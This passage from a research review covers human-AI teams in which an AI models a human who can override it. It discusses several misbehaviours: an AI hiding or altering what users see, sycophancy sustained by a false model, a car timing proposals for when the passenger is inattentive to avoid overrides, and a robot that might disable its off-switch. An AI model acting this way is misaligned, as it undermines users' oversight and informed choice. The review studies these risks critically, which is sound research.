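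But in this work the explanation corrects the human's picture of the robot's model. A human might understand that the rover skips a rock because its model treats the sensor as reliable, and still think the sensor is unreliable. Çelikok and colleagues' protocol also gives the AI no way to give explanations, although they suggest letting it show its predictions. An AI that can't explain can instead do what the human expects, an option described in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022). For the rover, that means visiting every rock.

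Demonstration may work better if the human can learn about the sensor's accuracy. The human in the calculations above never revises their view of it, however consistent the readings are. Suppose instead that they are 99% sure the sensor is 55% accurate but allow a 1% chance that it is 95% accurate. Ten readings of one rock would all agree about 0.3% of the time if the sensor were 55% accurate, and about 60% of the time if it were 95% accurate. After ten "good" readings in a row, this human thinks the sensor is about 68% likely to be the better one and the rock is 96% likely to be good. If they had started with a 10% chance of the better sensor, seven readings would have been enough to make them more than 95% sure the rock is good. The earlier figure of 15 readings is therefore largely due to assuming that the human has no doubts about their view of the sensor.

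Consistent readings don't prove that a sensor is accurate, because a sensor stuck on "good" would also give consistent readings. A careful human would want to see the rover drive to a few rocks and check. That takes time on the first trip but could save time on later ones. Çelikok and colleagues mention, as future work, modeling a human who learns the sensor's quality. They leave open how the two players' learning rates would affect the outcome.

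*Assisted Perception* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2020) describes an assistant that changes what the user sees. The assistant estimates the true state and learns how the user interprets observations from their actions in earlier tasks. It then shows a modified observation chosen to bring the user's belief close to its own. In a lander game, it exaggerates an indicator of the craft's tilt. Applied to the rover, this might mean showing the human fifteen "good" readings when the sensor had given one. The human would then believe the right thing about the rock, but would have no independent way to catch the AI's mistakes.

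### When the AI controls what the human sees

An AI can also have reasons to show the human less. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which neither player sees the world completely. The AI's action interferes with observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but told the human strictly more. One observation tells the human strictly more than another if someone could produce the second from the first by deleting information or adding noise, but not the other way round.

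They find three reasons why even an AI that wants what the human wants would interfere with what the human sees. One is that the AI has private information it can't communicate. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of a software package, and only the AI can see which are compatible with the user's other software. If the AI can't send a message, its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions. Every optimal pair of policies in this game involves hiding something. An AI with no private information never needs to interfere, as long as the human also plays optimally.

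Whether this counts as withholding information depends on whether the user knows the AI's rule. If they do, they can infer that the versions on the shortened list are the compatible ones, which is more than they could learn from the full list. Otherwise, they see only a list with gaps. Emmons and colleagues prove that when interference is judged this way, by the AI's whole policy, there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it. They also show that a human who knows the AI's policy can keep calibrated beliefs even if the AI interferes, although the human will be less certain.

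The AI may also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose it needs to know whether a user prefers computers with graphics processors, but neither available machine has one. If the user picks the better machine, the AI learns nothing about this preference. The AI can learn the answer from the user's choice if it makes one machine look as if it has a graphics processor. It wouldn't need to do this if the AI and the user could tell each other everything they know, or if they had agreed on a code.

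The last reason applies most directly to a centaur, because it comes from the human's limited rationality. A user is choosing between two settings, one worth 0 and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual identifies the better setting and gives its value, while a summary only identifies it. Under a Boltzmann rule with κ = 1, a user with the summary compares an expected 4 with 0 and earns about 3.93 on average. A user with the manual often chooses wrongly when the better setting is worth only 1, and earns about 3.86 on average. The user does better with the summary even though the AI has no private information. This result depends on the Boltzmann rule, which doesn't model the effort of reading a manual.

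Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, each worth the sum of two attributes. The human sees one attribute and the AI sees the other for some of the products. The AI can hide products, but that also hides what the human knows about them. When the human chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for the human. With a more rational human, it did best by hiding fewer. When the AI had no private information, hiding products only made things worse. These results come from 30,000 simulated trials per setting, with no human participants.

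Communication removes much of the reason to interfere, but it takes time and people may misunderstand it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when both players act optimally, extra communication never lowers their shared payoff, but a limited channel can make the AI defer to the human less often.

The human also has to believe the AI's message. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf is about to collapse. Its planned grasp is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator can't see the damage and puts the probability of collapse at 30%, so she expects the grasp to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. She can stop the robot only if it asks her first, and asking subtracts 100 from the payoff. If she doesn't treat the question as a warning,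 she will approve the grasp. The robot then gains nothing by asking, so it goes ahead and the shelf collapses.

The operator would stop the grasp if she thought the chance of damage was above 34%, and she can come to think so by watching what happens. In general, Tong shows that the expected number of outcomes she has to see is at least the change needed in her log odds divided by the average evidence in each outcome. The rover's human needed 15 extra readings because each one gave so little evidence. Here one toppled stack is enough to convince her, but only after the damage is done. The robot could instead ask only when it knows of a danger, so that the question itself is evidence. Tong assumes that the operator takes one round to absorb this, so she approves the first grasp and stops the later ones. If the discount factor is 0.95 and the robot thinks there is more than about a 12.5% chance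 that she is someone who would want to stop a dangerous grasp, this is better than never asking. Tong doesn't determine whether it is also better than waiting for her to learn from the outcomes.

Under the centaur's rules, the robot could propose leaving the shelf alone. But the operator would see that as a loss of 49, and she would order the grasp herself if her override cost were lower.

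## Tests with people and in larger tasks

Çelikok and colleagues tested their theory only on simulated humans who followed the override rule exactly. The most direct test with real people would be to have them do the same task with two assistants that differ only in whether they plan around a model of the user. Most studies of people working with AI make other comparisons, such as help with no help, so a good result in those studies is little evidence about whether modeling the user helps.

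### Advice that people accept

If people reject advice that seems wrong to them, an adviser may do better to recommend something slightly worse that they will accept. Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues tested this in *When Suboptimal Rules* (2015) with 300 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played one of two games with unintuitive solutions. In each game, 50 people had no adviser, 50 had an optimal adviser and 50 had a deliberately suboptimal one.

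In the first game, the participant offers to buy a company. Its value to the seller is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the seller accepts any offer above that value. The company is worth x times as much to the buyer. At x = 1.6, an offer of 60 loses money on average, though it can look sensible because the company is always worth more to the buyer than to the seller. The offer succeeds only if the seller's value is below 60, so that value averages 30 when the seller accepts. The company is then worth an average of 48 to the buyer, who has paid 60. The best offer is 0 whenever x is below 2, because every positive offer loses money on average, and 100 when x is above 2.

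The suboptimal adviser moved its advice towards offers that people find natural, especially when x was close to 2. At x = 1.6, it recommended about 11 instead of 0. An offer of 11 loses about 0.2 on average, while an offer of 60 loses 7.2. Without advice, 36% of people offered 60 or more. Participants could always enter any offer.

| Adviser | Offers within 10 of the best one, x below 2 | The same, x above 2 |
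|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 35% | 43% |
| Shaded | 40% | 64% |

Without an adviser, only 3% of participants made the best offer. In the second game, people estimated the chance that two students in a class share a birthday. Depending on the size of the class, 28–38% of those who received the correct answer still gave an estimate more than 20 percentage points off. With shaded answers, 16–32% were that far off.

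The advantage for x below 2 is small for groups of 50, and the significance tests Elmalech and colleagues report cover all three groups together, so the tests don't show that shaded advice beats optimal advice. The advantage for x above 2 is more convincing, though some of it may come from trust. At x = 3 the two advisers gave identical advice, yet people followed it more often when it came from the shaded adviser. Elmalech and colleagues suggest that this adviser's earlier, more plausible advice had earned people's trust.

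These results support planning around a person's response, but they fit the machine-optimistic rule badly. Entering a different offer took almost no effort, so the override cost was close to zero. Under the rule, each participant would then have made the offer they already thought best. Many instead moved towards the advice, and some went past it. When the shaded adviser recommended a little less than 100, between 16% and 30% of participants offered the full 100, which few people did without advice. Elmalech and colleagues think that even rejected advice can change how someone sees the problem. The modelled human in a centaur learns nothing from a proposal, so an AI that relied on this model would miss one way of helping.

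The shaded adviser also gave everyone the same advice, using a formula that Elmalech and colleagues admit they chose somewhat arbitrarily. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an AI can infer an individual's limits. *Intelligent Advice Provisioning for Repeated Interaction* (Levy and Sarne, 2016) presents two methods for giving advice over many rounds, one to raise the user's profit and the other to raise their satisfaction. Levy and Sarne tested both with hundreds of participants against no adviser, an optimal adviser, and a suboptimal adviser designed for single use. Each method did better than these alternatives on its main aim and at least as well on the other.

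The experiment in *Modeling Assistant's Autonomy Constraints as a Means for Improving Autonomous Assistant-Agent Design* (Altshuler and Sarne, 2018) is closer to a centaur, because the AI acts for the user instead of advising. It makes virtual investments while the user continuously controls how much autonomy it has. Users judge the AI by its results, even when a good decision turns out badly by chance. Suppose one investment has the higher expected return but loses money 40% of the time, while another earns slightly less on average and rarely loses. A user who sees a loss may restrict the AI, so the safer investment can earn more in the long run.

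Altshuler and Sarne's AI uses machine learning to predict how each option would affect its future autonomy, and weighs this against the quality of the decision. In tests with 679 people, they found this design highly effective by several measures, compared with an AI that always made the theoretically optimal decision. This is close to the ideal comparison, because both AIs invest but only one allows for the user's reaction. However, the AI predicts from patterns in behaviour, without modelling what users want or how they reason. The setting also casts doubt on the assumption that the override cost is constant, because how much autonomy people give this AI depends on its recent results.

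In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) tested whether financial incentives change how people use a machine's advice in decisions about bail. Paying participants to be accurate didn't make them more sensitive to the advice, but paying them to follow it did. In a centaur, a bonus for accepting proposals works like a higher override cost, so the override rule predicts the second result. The rule is also compatible with the first, since someone who trusts their own judgement more than the machine's expects to earn an accuracy bonus by ignoring the machine.

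Judges may behave differently from online participants. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) warns that these participants are not representative of experts, who make real decisions rather than only predictions. Online studies can still reveal general patterns, probably including the conflict between good advice and advice that people will accept.

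### Real players in Minecraft

The simulated centaurs worked on small maps with a handful of moves. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game has more than 20,000 possible actions, although only a few are valid at any moment. The assistant helps a player build a house but can't see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them earns 1 point, and each mistake subtracts 1. The assistant acts without asking permission, so the player corrects it by undoing its work.

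AssistanceZero trains the assistant using a neural network that predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A tree search uses these predictions to simulate the consequences of each action, and the network learns from the results. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard learning method without separate predictions or a search. Even with adjustments to help it, the PPO assistant built at most about 7% of the house for a simulated player. The AssistanceZero assistant built 27%, and the player's own building actions fell from 200 to 158. Once trained, the assistant did equally well without the search, so such an assistant may not need much computing power while helping someone.

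#### Which model of the player is realistic?

Before choosing a simulated player for the final assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight candidates with five real people, using data from 18 building sessions. They measured how well each candidate predicted people's actions (a lower score is better) and how quickly it built houses on its own. The table shows four of the eight, with prediction scores for people building alone.

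| Model of the player | Prediction score | House finished after 5 minutes | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, with noise (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking, with search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of people | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation plus search (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

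The noisy reward-seeking model approximates the Boltzmann rule, so this is a direct test of a common assumption about people. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, spreading the probability evenly over 20,000 actions would score about 9.9, which is better than this model did. It assigned high probability to efficient actions that people didn't take. Fitting the noise level to the data might have helped, but the model still couldn't have represented habits, such as the order in which someone likes to build.

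Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The piKL model starts from an imitation of people and uses search to move towards actions with a higher reward, while staying close to what a person would do. This closely resembles the earlier account of a person who incurs a penalty for departing from a default, except that the default probabilities q(a) come from recorded behaviour instead of being assumed. The piKL model matched people's speed well and predicted their actions almost as accurately as imitation alone.

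Laidlaw and colleagues also found that an imitation model with a memory of earlier events predicted people's behaviour better than one that used only the current state. This supports giving the modelled human an internal state, as the best-response model does. Another explanation is that the history improved predictions by indicating how skilled the player was.

#### The study with players

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with the piKL player and tested it on 16 people. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four more times: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an AI trained to imitate an expert human helper, and with that expert. The order varied between participants because people build a familiar house faster. Participants did not know which helper they had.

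| Helper | Average helpfulness rating, out of 5 (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| AI that imitates an expert | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero assistant | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls too tall, the player removed a block, and the assistant removed the other extra blocks. As in a centaur, the assistant inferred what the person wanted from an override, and this worked with people it had never played with.

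The study does not show how much the model of the player contributed. The assistant that imitated the expert was trained by an entirely different method, and its examples of expert help came from only nine sessions. To isolate the effect of the player model, Laidlaw and colleagues would have had to give participants a second AssistanceZero assistant, trained with a less realistic player model. They made that comparison only with simulated players, and there the piKL models seemed to produce the best assistants overall.

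### Chess partners who make human mistakes

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) compared strong chess partners that model a weaker player with one that doesn't. The weaker player was Maia, a neural network that imitates human players of a chosen rating, so no people took part. But Maia learned from tens of millions of human games, which makes its mistakes more realistic than those of a simulated passenger. In most of the tests, it played at about the 20th percentile of players on an online chess site.

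Each team consisted of Maia and a strong engine. In one format, a coin toss before every move decided which partner played it, and the partners couldn't consult each other. The opposing team paired Maia with Leela, a superhuman engine that doesn't account for its partner's weakness. The best partner in this format looked two moves ahead (one by each side), considered every outcome of the coin tosses, predicted what each player would do, and chose the move with the highest average chance of winning.

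Maia and this partner scored 66.5% against Maia and Leela, counting a draw as half a win, although the partner scored 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. The partner gave up 1.37 percentage points of winning chance per move, compared with Leela's 1.16. Maia gave up 3.37 points per move beside this partner and 4.21 beside Leela, so the improvement in Maia's moves was larger than the loss from the partner's weaker ones.

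A centaur could gain less from the same approach than this result suggests, because the partner also set traps for the Maia on the other team, and a centaur usually has no weak opponent to exploit. In a second format, called "hand and brain", the strong engine names a type of piece and Maia chooses a move with it. The best partner scored about 60% in this format, although its choices led its own Maia to play slightly worse moves than Maia would have chosen alone. Its advantage seems to have come from the opponents' mistakes.

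Hamade and colleagues also tested a strong partner that had a rough model of its teammate. They paired it with 23 versions of Maia, each trained to imitate one real player, but gave it only a generic model for the nearest rating. Its median score was 53.3%, and it beat Leela's team convincingly with 18 of the 23. Knowing a player's approximate rating therefore helped, but most of the advantage was lost. Partners designed for Maia had no success with a weakened conventional engine that played at Maia's level but made different kinds of mistakes. A partner therefore needs to model the kinds of mistakes its teammate makes as well as their strength.

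Since Kasparov's experiment in León, the best engines have come to play far better than any person, so a player who overrides one is now more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. In these games, Maia lost roughly three times as much winning chance per move as Leela, even with a helpful partner. A grandmaster would lose much less, but Hamade and colleagues didn't test whether a grandmaster could still improve an engine's play.

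They describe a different problem, in which players adopt a move that an engine recommends and then can't follow it up. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker hand, he often picks suboptimal moves that suit his partner better. This is the same kind of choice as the car's detour.

### Does the team beat its better member?

A human-AI team can do better than the human alone and still do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments, compared teams with whichever member did better alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to The Living Library. On average, the teams did significantly worse than their better member.

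Martech Zone, a marketing site, gives the average difference as a Hedges' g of −0.23, meaning teams scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than their better member alone. If scores follow a bell curve, an average team would be at about the 41st percentile of the better member's results. The site also claims that teams do worse than either member alone, which is wrong because the comparison is only with the better one. MIT Sloan reports that teams were most likely to succeed at creating content and at tasks where people outperform AI.

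The AI in those experiments is now more than three years old, and stronger AI could change the result in either direction. Better proposals should help teams, but the AI will also be the better member more often. When it is, each mistaken override by the human lowers the team's performance relative to the AI alone.

Under the theory of centaurs, the team need not outperform its better member. In the doughnut simulation, the centaur that takes the detour does much better than the passenger alone, but it is two steps slower than a car that nobody could override. It takes the extra steps because the passenger can override the car. Letting the passenger decide would be worth the delay if the passenger sometimes had information that the car lacked, but in that simulation the passenger never has any.

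People often know something the AI doesn't. In Laidlaw and colleagues' game, only the human can see the plan of the house, so an assistant working alone would mostly have to guess. The useful measure is therefore how much work the assistant saves the human, and comparing the team with the AI alone would be pointless.

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* that a human-AI team outperformed both the human and the AI working alone. In their study, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire on a 10-by-10 grid. At every step, the player puts out one burning tile while the fire spreads at random from the others. An AI trained on the game rates every burning tile from 0 to 1, and the system lets the player choose only among tiles rated within ε of the best.

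For example, if ε = 0.1 and the tiles are rated 1.00, 0.95 and 0.70, the player can choose either of the first two. The player has practically no choice at ε = 0, while at ε = 1 they can choose any burning tile. The system also adds a small random amount to the ratings of all tiles except the best. This makes the average score change smoothly with ε, so a search algorithm can find a good value of ε without testing every value.

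The AI alone did much better than people alone. With ε at its best value, about 0.1, people's results were 29.65% better than without help and 2.31% better than the AI's. The score counts tiles that catch fire, so if the AI alone lost 40 tiles, people with its help would lose about 39. People apparently chose slightly better than the AI among tiles that it rated almost equally.

A lead of 2.31% over the AI is small, and Straitouri and colleagues chose the best ε using the same games in which they measured the lead. Picking the best of many settings tends to exaggerate its advantage, because it is partly the best by luck. But the lead was statistically significant (p = 0.01), and teams beat the AI at several values of ε. The more serious limitation, which Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge, is that they tested only one simple game.

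The system succeeds by preventing the player from choosing tiles outside the set, which Çelikok and colleagues' centaur rules would allow at some override cost. In the terms of the override game, choosing a tile within the set has no override cost. The restriction prevents the worst mistakes, but it also blocks a player who has noticed something the AI missed.

The system also does not model the individual player. It uses the same ε for everyone and in every situation, and finding the best value takes many games. Straitouri and colleagues suggest that letting ε vary with the state of the game might improve results. It could also vary with the person, so that a skilled firefighter would have more tiles to choose from than a beginner. An experiment comparing a personal ε with a common one would test whether modelling the user improves on narrowing the choices alone.

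## When the human model is wrong, and when help becomes manipulation

An AI that tailors its help to one person can do harm if its model of that person is wrong, or if the model is accurate and the AI uses it against their interests. Both risks come from the AI's ability to predict what someone will accept, which is also what makes it useful.

### Growing confident in a false model

Bayes' rule compares the AI's candidate models of the human only with each other. If none of them is right, the AI's belief still moves to whichever model predicts the human's responses best.

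Suppose a passenger gets carsick when reading on the winding back road, and so overrides half of the car's proposals to take it. The car models only two kinds of passenger, a tempted one who would override 70% of these proposals to get to the doughnut shop and a patient one who would override 20%, and neither gets carsick. If the car starts from even odds, it assigns a 94% probability to the passenger being tempted after ten overrides in 20 responses, and 99.6% after 20 in 40. The car then turns onto the back road earlier, where a tempted passenger would be more likely to accept, so the carsick passenger gets a longer stretch of bends.

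The car had enough evidence to detect its mistake. Someone who overrides 70% of the time has less than a 1% chance of overriding 20 or fewer times in 40 responses. But comparing the two candidates with each other doesn't include this check, so a designer has to add it.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) shows how a false model can keep bad behaviour going. In its main example, a language model chooses between honesty and sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Its beliefs settle entirely on the wrong model that best fits what it observes. Let p_S and p_H measure how favourably the environment rewards sycophancy and honesty, with 0.5 as the neutral point. Sycophancy can persist unless p_H > 0.5 > p_S. With p_S = 0.6 and p_H = 0.9, sycophancy can therefore persist even though honesty earns more. The example doesn't include a passenger, but it suggests that a designer can't always correct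 an AI with a false model by rewarding good behaviour more than bad behaviour.

### Obedience under a wrong model

The damage also depends on what the model leaves out. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The human and the robot share a reward θᵀφ(s, a), a weighted sum of an action's features φ, such as duration and comfort, but only the human knows the weights θ. The human's orders follow the Boltzmann rule, so they are sometimes wrong. The robot estimates θ from the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate.

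With a correct model, the ideal robot does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and it does better unless the human is perfectly rational. In the long run, it follows an order only if the order is optimal.

A robot whose model leaves out features that a person cares about can do worse than one that simply obeys. Suppose a car's model includes only travel time, and three roads take 10, 15 and 20 minutes. Someone who dislikes driving wants the first road and someone who enjoys it wants the third, but no weight on time makes the 15-minute road the single best choice. If a passenger tells the car to take that road because it has the fewest bends, the model can't account for the order, so the car won't follow it.

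In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually reached the full advantage over blind obedience. Designers should therefore err towards including too many features.

Misjudging how noisy the human is can matter less. If the robot picks the weights that make the orders most probable, a wrong noise level multiplies all the weights by the same number, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. But the ideal robot also has a prior, and the assumed noise determines how far the orders shift that prior, so a wrong noise level can change the robot's actions. A centaur's AI also starts from a prior, so it has the same weakness.

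Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to detect missing features. An estimate based on a single order should nearly always reproduce that order, because some set of weights usually makes that order the best. The robot therefore obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it could have explained each one on its own. If it often couldn't, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

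In a centaur, the human's override always takes effect, so the human doesn't depend on the AI's willingness to obey. But a wrong model of the human leads to bad proposals. As a safeguard, the AI could propose what the human would have done on their own whenever none of its candidate models predicts the human's overrides well.

### How accurate the model has to be

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that behavioural models will in practice contain errors, so it matters how much those errors affect the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far a person's behaviour can depart from the standard models of optimal and noisy choice before the inference goes wrong. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds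 that a very mild error in the behavioural model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Under the Boltzmann rule with κ = 1, someone who picks one of two roads 99% of the time values it 4.6 more than the other, and someone who picks it 99.99% of the time values it 9.2 more. A hundred trips would barely distinguish the two people. But an AI judging whether the preferred road is worth a toll of 7 would conclude that it isn't for the first person and is for the second.

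Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They too can construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but they choose these biases adversarially. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. These assumptions exclude the worst case, so the two sets of results are compatible. Whether real human biases satisfy the assumptions is an empirical question.

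Çelikok and colleagues reply that the model only has to be useful. This holds when a false model leads to the same help as the true one. In their street map, a car that mistakes a γ of 7.5 for 5 still takes the right detour. The reply fails for the carsick passenger, whose overrides have a different cause and need a different remedy.

The human model can also fail because the AI changes the conditions in which it learned that model. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that a reward inferred from behaviour in existing environments may no longer apply once an AI has altered them. A passenger whom the car has kept away from doughnuts for a year may no longer be tempted, and the car won't detect the change if it keeps taking the detour.

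Planning also makes errors worse. If the model overrates one proposal in twenty, a planner that compares all twenty is likely to choose that one.

### What a penalty for overrides encourages

Even an AI with an accurate model can behave badly if its rewards are wrong. The designer's penalty c_m is meant to spare the human effort, but it can also discourage the AI from making proposals that the human would usefully correct.

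Suppose a car can propose a shortcut or the main road. The shortcut is worth 6 if it is open and −4 if it is closed, and the car thinks there is a 70% chance that it is open. The main road is worth 4. The passenger can read a road sign that the car can't, and overriding the car loses them 3. If the car proposes a closed shortcut, they override it and take the main road, because accepting would lose them 8. If the car proposes the main road when the shortcut is open, they accept, because that loses them only 2.

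Proposing the shortcut is worth 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (4 − c_m), or 5.4 − 0.3c_m, to the car.

| Penalty c_m | Value of proposing the shortcut | Value of proposing the main road | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 4 | Shortcut |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4 | Shortcut |
| 5 | 3.9 | 4 | Main road |

The shortcut proposal is worth 4.5 to the passenger after subtracting the trouble of overriding. A car that is penalized 5 for an override avoids it and leaves the passenger with 4. In this example, a penalty equal to what the passenger loses by overriding would give the car the right incentive, but the designer sets the penalty, c_m, before anyone knows how large that loss is.

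A larger penalty c_m can give the car a reason to make its proposal when the passenger is inattentive. Suppose the car will propose the shortcut anyway and can only choose when. If it waits until the passenger is reading a message, they will miss the sign and accept. The proposal is then worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3, regardless of c_m. Once c_m exceeds 8, the car prefers to wait, even though it then drives into a closed road 30% of the time. The override cost c_h can also vary, so a planning AI may have a reason to seek situations where overriding is troublesome.

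Some learning algorithms don't develop such habits. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the MDP to cases where the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose, for example because a supervisor stepped in. It shows that some common algorithms completely ignore these changes, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that lower their reward. Developers can therefore choose an algorithm that keeps an agent from learning to get around interruptions.

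Such a difference can arise from how an algorithm records what happened. Suppose the car proposes the shortcut, the passenger overrides it, and the trip along the main road earns 4. If the algorithm records "main road, 4", it learns about roads but not about overrides. If it records the proposal instead, as "shortcut, 4, minus the penalty", it learns what its proposals lead to once the passenger has responded, so it can learn to avoid overrides.

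The AI in a centaur has to anticipate the human's overrides to find the detour around the doughnut shop, so making it ignore them would remove the benefit along with the risk.

### When an AI should want correction

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues ask when an AI has a reason of its own to accept correction. A robot that has the same payoff as the human can immediately take an action worth U to the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates this as a game of incomplete information, in which chance draws U, the human knows U, and the robot has only a belief about it.

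If the human is rational, waiting never does worse than the alternatives, because the human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Suppose the robot thinks U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. On average, acting immediately is worth 6 and waiting is worth 8, because the human blocks the action when U is −10.

Human error weakens the argument for waiting. If the human makes the right decision with probability p in both cases, waiting is worth 8p − 2(1 − p), which exceeds the 6 from acting immediately only if p is above 0.8. In this symmetric example, the robot defers only if the human is right more often than the robot expects to be. At p = 0.9, a robot that is 80% sure waits, but one that is 95% sure goes ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which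 shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

They also derive a general formula for when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, and its slope π′ measures how closely the human's decisions follow what the action is worth. C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The robot therefore has the strongest incentive to wait when it is very uncertain and the human is reliable.

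In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot in their model learns only from whether the human presses the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and only then decide.

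The centaur's rules avoid the central danger, since the AI must always propose and the human can always refuse, but the AI still has an incentive to prevent overrides. The car that was 99.6% sure its passenger was tempted would treat overrides as lapses to prevent, even though they were the only sign that it had misunderstood the passenger.

### Whose preference counts

Even when the car's model of the passenger is right, the car has the harder problem of choosing which of the passenger's conflicting preferences to serve. On the way to the restaurant the passenger wants the vegan meal, but outside the shop they want the doughnut. Çelikok and colleagues favour the earlier preference. In their example, the passenger has recruited the AI for help with eating healthily and regrets the doughnut afterwards. The researchers measure success by the undiscounted sum of rewards.

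There is a good case for this choice, because the passenger made the plan calmly and asked for help with it. If they also regret the doughnut, they prefer the meal both before and after the temptation. Being near the shop makes them want the doughnut more, but it doesn't make the doughnut any better. In the earlier example with γ = 1, a doughnut worth 10, and a meal worth 20 three steps later, the passenger prefers the doughnut only when it is less than two steps away.

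But a passenger who starts the trip outside the shop prefers the doughnut from the beginning, so how long each preference lasts proves little. The model also doesn't predict regret, since a discount function applies only to future rewards. Çelikok and colleagues add the regret to the story. People who have just eaten may also be poor judges of how hungry they were.

The later self may also know more. The passenger may have missed lunch, or heard that the restaurant is closed. Sometimes the plan itself is unreasonable. If someone plans to drive for ten hours without a break and sensibly wants to stop after four, a car that follows the original plan would avoid the rest stop.

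The passenger may also have no single ranking that underlies both choices. *The Specification Trap* distinguishes doubt about which utility function a person has from doubt about whether they have one. An AI that represents only the first kind will keep looking for the passenger's true preference and could become confident that it has found one. The case for siding with the earlier self is therefore much stronger when the passenger has asked for help with this temptation than when the AI has decided for itself which preference is the considered one.

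### Telling a nudge from manipulation

Çelikok and colleagues describe their AI as nudging people towards better decisions. The early detour works because a passenger who discounts steeply hardly cares about two extra steps in the distant future, and the car is using the same bias that makes the doughnut tempting. A restaurant could pay the car's manufacturer to bring passengers to its door in the same way, so the detour needs something more than the technique to count as a nudge, perhaps the passenger's consent, openness about the detour and an easy way to refuse it.

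Requiring consent rules out the paid detour, because the passenger asked for help with eating healthily, not for a sponsor's choice of restaurant. But the car will be acting on consent the passenger gave earlier, against what they want at the time. It could reduce this problem by asking the passenger to review the arrangement at a neutral time, such as the next morning, and letting them cancel it.

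Openness means that the car tells the passenger what the detour is for. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. It adds that people can be almost perfect agents in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others. A passenger who doesn't know that the detour is meant to avoid the doughnut shop can't take that into account. The simulations can't show whether the detour would still work if the car explained it, because the machine-optimistic human never considers why the car proposes anything. A real passenger might be grateful for the detour, or might go to the shop anyway because they object to being steered away from it.

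Making the car easy to refuse conflicts with the simulated results, in which the car could help its tempted passenger only when overriding it was a nuisance. Asking the passenger earlier can reduce this conflict. For the example with γ = 1, the table shows how much the passenger thinks they lose from a detour that delays the meal by two steps.

| Distance to the doughnut when the car asks | Perceived loss |
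|---|---|
| 6 steps | 0.33 |
| 10 steps | 0.18 |
| 20 steps | 0.06 |

At 20 steps, the passenger accepts even if refusing is very easy. But the map must have a suitable turning that early, and the loss still seems small to the passenger because they discount the future steeply. Early timing makes refusal easier, but it doesn't replace openness or consent.

### Preserving options instead of inferring goals

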